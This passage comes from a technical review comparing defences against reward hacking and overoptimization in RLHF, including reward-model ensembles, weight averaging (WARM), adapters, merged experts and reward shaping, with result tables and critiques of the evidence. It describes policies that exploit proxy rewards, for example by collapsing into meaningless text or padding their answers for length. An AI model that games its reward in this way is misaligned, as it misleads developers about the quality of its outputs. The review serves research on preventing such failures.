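During PPO with 7-billion-parameter reward models and no KL penalty, u generally rose as the gap between the proxy and gold scores widened. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models, chosen to match the single model's total size, tracked the gap less well, especially on TL;DR, and using five such models didn't help. The researchers also computed the disagreement of three 7-billion-parameter models, a fairer stand-in for a full ensemble, but didn't train a policy against it.

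They then trained policies on human preference data and compared the answers in pairs.

| Comparison | Assistant answers: wins / losses | TL;DR: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-by-answer penalty against plain PPO | 33.5% / 27% | 50% / 30% |
| Answer-by-answer penalty against three 3-billion-parameter models | 39.5% / 31% | 64% / 26% |
| AdvPO against answer-by-answer penalty | 36% / 24.5% | 67% / 30% |
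| AdvPO against PPO with reference answers | 35.5% / 25% | 55% / 39% |
| AdvPO against AdvPO without reference answers | 36.5% / 30.5% | 74% / 17% |

On TL;DR, much of AdvPO's advantage comes from the reference answers, which were good summaries from the dataset. AdvPO beat a version without them by almost the same margin as it beat plain PPO. Against PPO with the same reference answers, it won 55 and lost 39 of 100 comparisons, a difference that could be chance. The results still suggest that one larger model with an uncertainty estimate that takes little compute can beat an ensemble of smaller models with about the same total size.

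Computing M requires the reward model's training data, which the developer of a policy may not have. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, avoid this by comparing several answers to the same prompt. For each answer, they compute how little the head's weights would have to change to move its score from above the group's average to below it, or the reverse:

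Δ = |score − group average| / ‖z − average features of the group‖.

Answers with a small Δ then have less influence on the policy, and the least reliable ones can even push it in the opposite direction. The method had the highest win rate in most of the settings tested, ahead of both AdvPO and a variance-penalized ensemble. But without the training data, it can't distinguish well-studied features from unknown ones, so it treats equal changes in either as equally risky. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) takes an intermediate approach, penalizing features that are unusual among the starting policy's answers.

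### Intervals from predicted quantiles

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (June 2026), Pan, Yang and colleagues train a reward model to predict several quantiles of an answer's rating instead of one score. They then use held-out ratings to choose how many neighbouring quantiles an interval must span to contain the true rating 90% of the time. A wide interval marks an unreliable score, and their method, UARM, would give such answers less weight during policy training.

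The table compares UARM with other uncertainty estimates, including dropout and a deep ensemble. It gives each method's mean squared error on the half of the test answers to which that method assigned the lowest uncertainty.

| Dataset | Random half | Dropout | Deep ensemble | UARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.611 | 0.437 | 0.433 | 0.387 |
| UltraFeedback | 1.481 | 0.949 | 0.473 | 0.383 |
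| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.173 | 0.073 | 0.110 | 0.013 |

UARM had the lowest error on all three datasets, although another interval method came close on HelpSteer, with an error of 0.396. A method can have a low error by predicting ratings well or by estimating well which predictions are reliable, and this measure doesn't separate the two.

The "deep ensemble" may also not be a full ensemble in Coste and colleagues' sense, because its members may have been heads on a shared backbone. Every method used the same Llama 3 reward model with a small network on top, and training could last up to 600 epochs, which would be practical if only the small network was trained.

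Pan and colleagues say in the abstract that UARM reduces reward hacking, but their experiments only test predictions on existing answers. They acknowledge that they still need to evaluate policy training. The 90% guarantee also requires new answers to resemble the held-out ones, and a policy that exploits the reward model produces answers that differ from them.

### Penalizing disagreement or taking the mean

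Losing the disagreement signal matters only if policies do better with it than with the mean reward alone. The strongest evidence that they do comes from PPO. Penalizing disagreement beat using the mean for Coste and colleagues' full ensembles when there was no KL penalty, and for UP-RLHF's diversified adapters.

AdvPO's answer-by-answer penalty is another useful test because the reward model was the same with and without it. On TL;DR, the penalty won 50 comparisons and lost 30, which is unlikely to be due to chance. On assistant answers, it won 67 and lost 54, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

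Other results show little or no benefit. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues found no significant gain from subtracting the standard deviation. Afrin and Shihab used five reward models to choose among 32 solutions to each of 120 mathematics problems, applying every rule to the same solutions. The mean picked a correct solution for 12 problems, and the minimum and the disagreement penalty each did so for 13. With so few correct solutions available, the experiment could have missed a worthwhile improvement, but it gives no reason to prefer the penalty.

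Some systems use a penalty without testing it separately. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a recommender system, subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean of several reward models. Its developers compare the whole ensemble with a single model, and they acknowledge that this doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

Differences in how hard each policy was optimized help explain the conflicting results. Most of the studies that found no benefit used best-of-n sampling with modest n or a KL penalty that kept the policy near its starting point. The clearest benefits came when PPO ran with little or no KL penalty, or when many labels were wrong. Under mild optimization, the policy may rarely produce the answers on which ensemble members disagree most, so uncertainty estimates would have little chance to help.

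Hahami and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from theory. The β in their variance coefficient, 1/(2β), is also the KL coefficient, so raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 lowers the variance coefficient from 50 to 5. With a strong enough KL penalty, the mean is nearly optimal. They use the same β for both only for simplicity, and a developer could set the two separately. A variance coefficient of 50 would greatly magnify the errors in a variance estimated from five members.

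On this evidence, a developer who uses weight averaging with a strong KL penalty probably loses little by not being able to see when ensemble members disagree. Seeing that disagreement is likely to be more useful when the policy can move far from its starting point, provided that the members would disagree about the answers it learns to exploit.

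## Direct comparisons under optimization

Most of the evidence for weight averaging, adapters and heads comes from the researchers who proposed them. Later papers on other defences often include WARM or a full ensemble as a baseline. Researchers testing a new defence want it to win, but they have little reason to favour one baseline over another, so the differences between baselines are often more useful here than the main result.

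### Merging experts into one reward model

UMM-RM, which Fu and Xue published in December 2025 and revised in October 2026, is a close relative of WARM. It also averages weights, but it trains the parts to be averaged inside one model. In a transformer, attention layers move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers process each token separately. Fu and Xue copy the feed-forward layers of a supervised model into eight identical "experts" each. One of these, the shared expert, processes every token. A small network called a router also picks m of the other seven for each token, where m is 2, 4 or 6. If u is the layer's input, its output during training is

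α·FFN₀(u) + (1 − α)·Σ πₑ·FFNₑ(u),

where FFN₀ is the shared expert, the sum runs over the chosen experts, and the router's weights πₑ add up to one. Fu and Xue normally set α to 0.75.

After training, they replace the eight experts in each layer with a single one, whose weights are

Θ = α·Θ₀ + (1 − α)·Σ sₑΘₑ.

This sum runs over all seven routed experts. The weights sₑ start equal, and Fu and Xue adjust them for up to 200 steps on 1,000 of the training pairs, keeping everything else fixed. The merged model is the same size as an ordinary reward model.

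Three quarters of each merged layer still comes from the shared expert, and with equal sₑ, each routed expert contributes only 3.6%. If the experts' errors were independent and merging worked like averaging predictions, the error variance would fall to 0.57 of a single expert's, the same as with 1.75 equally weighted members. Under the same assumptions, three-member WARM would lower it to 0.33. So if UMM-RM does better than WARM, the reason is probably not a larger reduction in variance.

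#### PPO on TinyLlama

Fu and Xue tested the method on TinyLlama-1.1B with 3,000 steps of PPO on AlpacaFarm instructions and a KL coefficient of 0.01. They compared it with a single reward model, an ensemble of four reward models trained from different seeds, and WARM, for which they averaged the weights of three reward models trained at different learning rates.

The gold score rose early and then collapsed with the single reward model. UMM-RM with four or six active experts generally led to higher gold scores than WARM or the ensemble under any of its three combining rules. Its gold scores also fell after their peak, but by much less than the single model's.

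The gold reward model, based on LLaMA2-13B, was trained on the same human preference data as the proxies. In Gao and colleagues' set-up, the gold model instead labels the proxies' training data. The gold scores here are therefore only a larger model's estimate of quality. If the labellers favoured long answers, both the gold and proxy models would learn that bias, and the gold score could keep rising while a policy exploited it.

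Fu and Xue also had GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, compare the final policies' answers.

| Active experts in UMM-RM | Opponent | UMM-RM wins | Ties | UMM-RM loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Single reward model | 30.6% | 45.5% | 23.9% |
| 4 | Ensemble, mean | 11.8% | 71.1% | 17.1% |
| 4 | Ensemble, minimum | 27.0% | 63.4% | 9.6% |
| 4 | Ensemble, variance penalty | 16.5% | 73.9% | 9.6% |
| 6 | Single reward model | 36.4% | 42.3% | 21.3% |
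| 6 | Ensemble, mean | 22.0% | 60.4% | 17.6% |
| 6 | Ensemble, minimum | 28.3% | 60.2% | 11.5% |
| 6 | Ensemble, variance penalty | 23.9% | 62.4% | 13.7% |
| 6 | Starting policy | 36.4% | 34.3% | 29.3% |

The table has no row for WARM because Fu and Xue compared it only by gold score. With four active experts, UMM-RM lost to the ensemble mean, even though the gold model generally scored UMM-RM higher. If the comparison used all 805 prompts in AlpacaFarm's standard evaluation set, UMM-RM would have had about 138 losses and 95 wins, a gap too large to explain by the choice of prompts. With six active experts, it would have had about 177 wins and 142 losses, which is at the edge of statistical significance.

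The last row shows that PPO achieved little in this experiment, since even the policy trained with the best reward model beat the starting policy by only seven points. The reward models may have been too weak to produce a larger gain. In a separate accuracy test, the single TinyLlama reward model chose the preferred answer in only 44.6% of helpfulness pairs, which is worse than guessing, and the best UMM-RM reached 57.6%.

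Merging itself may not improve protection against overoptimization. With six active experts, the merged model led to a higher peak gold score than the unmerged version, but the score then declined, whereas with the unmerged version it generally kept rising. Of the four values of α that Fu and Xue tried, 0.75 gave the highest peak, 0.5 gave the highest final score, and 0.1 led to clear overoptimization. They describe no similar search for WARM's settings.

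#### Measured time

The clearest benefit of merging is speed. Fu and Xue timed the methods on one GPU, scoring 32 answers at a time.

| Method | Training time | Time to score 32 answers | Relative scoring time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1 hour | 382 ms | 1.00 |
| UMM-RM, merged | 2 hours | 382 ms | 1.00 |
| UMM-RM, unmerged | 1.5 hours | 914 ms | 2.39 |
| Four-model ensemble | 4 hours | 1,544 ms | 4.04 |

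WARM was not timed, but training three reward models at an hour each would take about three hours, and the weight-averaged model would score responses as fast as a single model.

If each of the 3,000 PPO steps scores a new batch of 256 answers, scoring takes about 2.5 hours in total with a merged model and 10.3 hours with the ensemble. If a "step" instead means one of the four updates that PPO makes on each batch, the totals are about 0.6 and 2.6 hours. The run also includes generating the answers and updating the policy, so the whole run takes less than four times as long with the ensemble.

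### WARM against rescaled rewards

A developer can also keep a single reward model and rescale its scores before using them to train the policy. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with WARM in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, using Google's Gemma2-2B and about 33,000 examples from UltraFeedback. For WARM, they averaged five reward models trained with different seeds and learning rates.

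Min-max rescaling maps the lowest score so far to 0 and the highest to 1. The team's own method, Preference as Reward (PAR), uses

reward = σ(r − r_ref),

where r_ref is the score of an answer that the starting policy gave to the same prompt. By default, PAR averages this over ten such answers, although one worked about as well. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the result is the probability that the new answer beats the old one. Raising r from 0 to 1 point above the reference increases the reward from 0.50 to 0.73, but going from 5 to 6 points above it adds only 0.004. The policy therefore gains almost nothing from extreme scores.

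After one epoch of PPO, the policies answered AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard set of instructions, and DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, judged the answers. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for the effect of answer length on the judge.

| Policy | Length-controlled win rate over starting policy | Average length | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Plain PPO | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
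| WARM | 60.7% | 1,073 | 4.73 |
| Min-max rescaling | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

A win rate of 0.1% means plain PPO had ruined the policy. When asked for help with a presentation on computer chips in aerospace, it answered with a meaningless string of technical and cosmic terms. WARM prevented this collapse, but the table doesn't show that it beats a single reward model used with care. Fu and colleagues evaluated every policy at the end of the epoch, long after the plain policy's best point, and they acknowledge that even PAR improves the best checkpoint only slightly. Plain PPO also did better when they raised its KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1.

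Part of the benefit of min-max rescaling may also come from a stronger KL penalty. If the scores span 20 points, rescaling divides the reward by 20 but leaves the KL penalty unchanged. The best policy is then the same as with the original reward and a KL coefficient of 0.1, 20 times the 0.005 used here. A developer can get that effect by raising the coefficient, without training a second reward model.

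The study included no prediction ensemble, so it can't show whether WARM matches one.

### Six averaged models and five separate ones

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide a better test of that question in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, using models with 8 billion parameters. Their method, EPPO, uses a single reward model and penalizes a change in the size of the policy's internal activations at its last layer. GPT-4 compared the EPPO policy's answers with those of policies trained against five-member ensembles and six-member WARM, all based on Llama 3.

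The table gives EPPO's wins minus its losses, in percentage points. A smaller number means a stronger opponent.

| EPPO's opponent | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | AlpacaFarm | TL;DR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model, plain PPO | 69 | 68 | 56 | 53 | 61.5 |
| One reward model, KL penalty | 48 | 25 | 31 | 39 | 35.8 |
| Five models, mean | 55 | 55 | 41 | 32 | 45.8 |
| Five models, minimum | 33 | 50 | 22 | 38 | 35.8 |
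| Five models, variance penalty | 49 | 52 | 28 | 16 | 36.3 |
| WARM, six models | 45 | 42 | 34 | 20 | 35.3 |

WARM did better than the mean of five models on all four test sets, which supports the claim by Ramé and colleagues that averaging weights can beat averaging predictions. Averaged across the test sets, WARM was also about level with the two cautious rules. This is the best independent evidence that WARM can match a full ensemble, but it is indirect because the WARM and ensemble policies were never compared directly, and WARM had one more member. Despite the similar averages, the minimum was 12 points stronger than WARM on helpfulness and 18 points weaker on TL;DR.

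A single reward model with a KL penalty did as well on average as WARM or any of the ensembles. Miao and colleagues tuned the penalty's coefficient by choosing the best-performing of five values, whereas they ran WARM and the ensembles under plain PPO. The similar results of WARM and the ensembles may mean only that each prevented most of the damage that a KL penalty would have prevented. None prevented all of it, since a separate detector of unusual answers still found signs of reward hacking in policies trained with WARM and with each ensemble.

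### Full ensembles against other single-model methods

A substitute that matches a full ensemble may still do worse than a single reward model with a different safeguard. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model that also predicts the next token of the answers in its training data. If the policy writes a token to which this model gives a probability below 0.0001, their method, BSPO, assigns that token a very low value during training. This steers the policy away from answers unlike those the reward model was trained on.

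Dai and colleagues compared BSPO with baselines that included ensembles of four reward models differing only in their seed. The reward models had 774 million, 1.1 billion or 2.7 billion parameters. The policy was Alpaca-7B, and a gold model with 8 billion parameters supplied both the labels and the final scores. Dai and colleagues report that the ensembles still led to overoptimization, while BSPO's gold score kept rising and ended highest at all three sizes. With the variance penalty, the policy's answers grew almost to the maximum length, as they did under plain PPO. Using the ensemble's minimum reward kept them shorter. BSPO also did best in a run with 15% wrong labels.

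These results agree with Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that ensemble members trained from one pretrained model share some exploits. They also suggest that a substitute could copy such an ensemble perfectly and still leave much of the problem unsolved. Dai and colleagues didn't test WARM, adapters or heads.

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, tested a multi-head reward model that followed the design of Yan and colleagues. All their reward models used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. On RewardBench, the multi-head model reached 81.4% accuracy, slightly below the 82.9% of a single ordinary reward model. An ensemble of five separate models reached 84.8% when it used the mean of their rewards and 82.4% when it used the minimum.

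This test used fixed answers, so it doesn't measure resistance to optimization. The design also adds a second training phase with a different loss, which may have lowered the heads' accuracy. Sun and colleagues' own method, which predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each answer's score, was 84.2% accurate with about a fifth of the ensemble's compute. The policy trained with it reached a higher peak win rate than those trained with the other uncertainty methods.

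Newer studies still mostly use full ensembles as the baseline. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) trains five separate reward models and runs reinforcement learning against them with no KL penalty. That setting would also be a demanding test of the substitutes.

### When a substitute matches an ensemble

The table lists the main experiments comparing substitutes with full ensembles, including those by the methods' inventors. The members and training columns list their entries in the same order as the comparison.

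| Study | Comparison | Reward model size | Members | Reward model training | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramé and colleagues | Averaged weights with averaged predictions | PaLM-XXS | 2 and 2 | The same two runs | Larger PaLM reward model |
| Miao and colleagues | WARM with full ensemble, through a third method | 8 billion | 6 and 5 | 6 runs and 5 runs | GPT-4 |
| Fu and Xue | UMM-RM with WARM and full ensemble | 1.1 billion | 8 experts, 3 and 4 | 2 hours, about 3 hours and 4 hours | 13-billion gold model; GPT-4.1 nano, except for WARM |
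| Fu and colleagues | WARM with rescaled scores | 2 billion | 5 and 1 | 5 runs and 1 run | DeepSeek-V3 |
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | Adapters with full ensemble, best-of-n only | 7 billion | 3 and 3 | 1 full run plus 3 adapters, and 3 full runs | GPT-4 |
| Zhai and colleagues | Adapters with one full model | 350 million and 7 billion | 5 and 1 | 1.25% of parameters (7-billion model) and all of them | Gold models, 6 and 3 billion |
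| Ahmed and colleagues | Heads with full ensemble | 1.3 billion | 3 and 3 | 1 epoch and 9 epochs in total | 6.7-billion gold model |
| Sun and colleagues | Heads with full ensemble, fixed answers only | 8 billion | Several heads and 5 models | 1 run in two phases and 5 runs | RewardBench labels |
| Dai and colleagues | Full ensemble with BSPO | 774 million to 7 billion | 4 and 1 | 4 runs and 1 run | 8-billion gold model; GPT-4o |

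None of the adapter studies in the table used reinforcement learning to train policies against both adapters and a full ensemble. The evidence that adapters match a full ensemble comes only from best-of-n sampling. The evidence that shared-backbone heads do so comes from one study, which used three ensemble members.

#### No significant difference

A small experiment can miss a real difference between a substitute and a full ensemble. Suppose a judge compares the two on 200 prompts, and the substitute wins 20%, loses 20% and ties 60%. The estimated difference is zero, but its 95% interval runs from about −9 to +9 points. UMM-RM with six active experts beat a single reward model by 15 points, so a 9-point loss could cancel more than half of such a gain. Narrowing the interval to ±3 points would take about 1,700 prompts.

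Adding prompts reduces only the uncertainty about two particular policies, and training again with new seeds would produce different policies. Claiming equivalence convincingly would require stating in advance how much of the ensemble's benefit a developer could accept losing, and then showing that the whole interval lies within that limit.

#### Equal members and equal compute

Methods with the same number of members can need very different amounts of compute. Ahmed and colleagues' full ensemble had nine times as much training as their heads, and adapters save memory but don't reduce the number of scoring passes. The fairest comparison depends on which resource the developer is short of. Zhang, Ton and colleagues matched the ensemble's total size to that of a single model, and Ono and colleagues also built their three-member ensemble from smaller models. Both groups found that a single larger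 model with an extra safeguard usually did better than the ensemble.

The cleanest way to compare weight averaging with a prediction ensemble is to train several reward models from a shared starting point, then optimize one policy against the average of their predictions and another against a single model made by averaging their weights. Both methods use the same reward models, so the comparison requires no extra reward model training. Ramé and colleagues did this with only two reward models, and neither Miao and colleagues nor Fu and Xue used the same number of reward models for both methods.

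#### Stopping too early

Methods can also look alike because the policy has not had time to exploit their differences. The theory of Hahami and colleagues suggests that a heavy KL penalty can hide differences between combining rules.

Longer training can change how these methods compare. In the reward-shaping study by Fu and colleagues, WARM, min-max rescaling and PAR all had win rates between 60% and 71% after one epoch. In a second epoch, the win rates of WARM and min-max rescaling fell, while PAR's stayed high.

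Dai and colleagues saw a similar change in a run with a 7-billion-parameter reward model and GPT-4o as the judge. The BSPO policy won 52.8% of comparisons with the policy trained on the ensemble minimum after 79 steps, and 56.8% after 158 steps. The plain PPO policy was slightly better than the starting policy at the first checkpoint and worse than it at the second. At 79 steps, BSPO was already clearly ahead of plain PPO, winning 57.7% of comparisons, but its small lead over the ensemble minimum would have been easy to miss in an experiment that stopped there.
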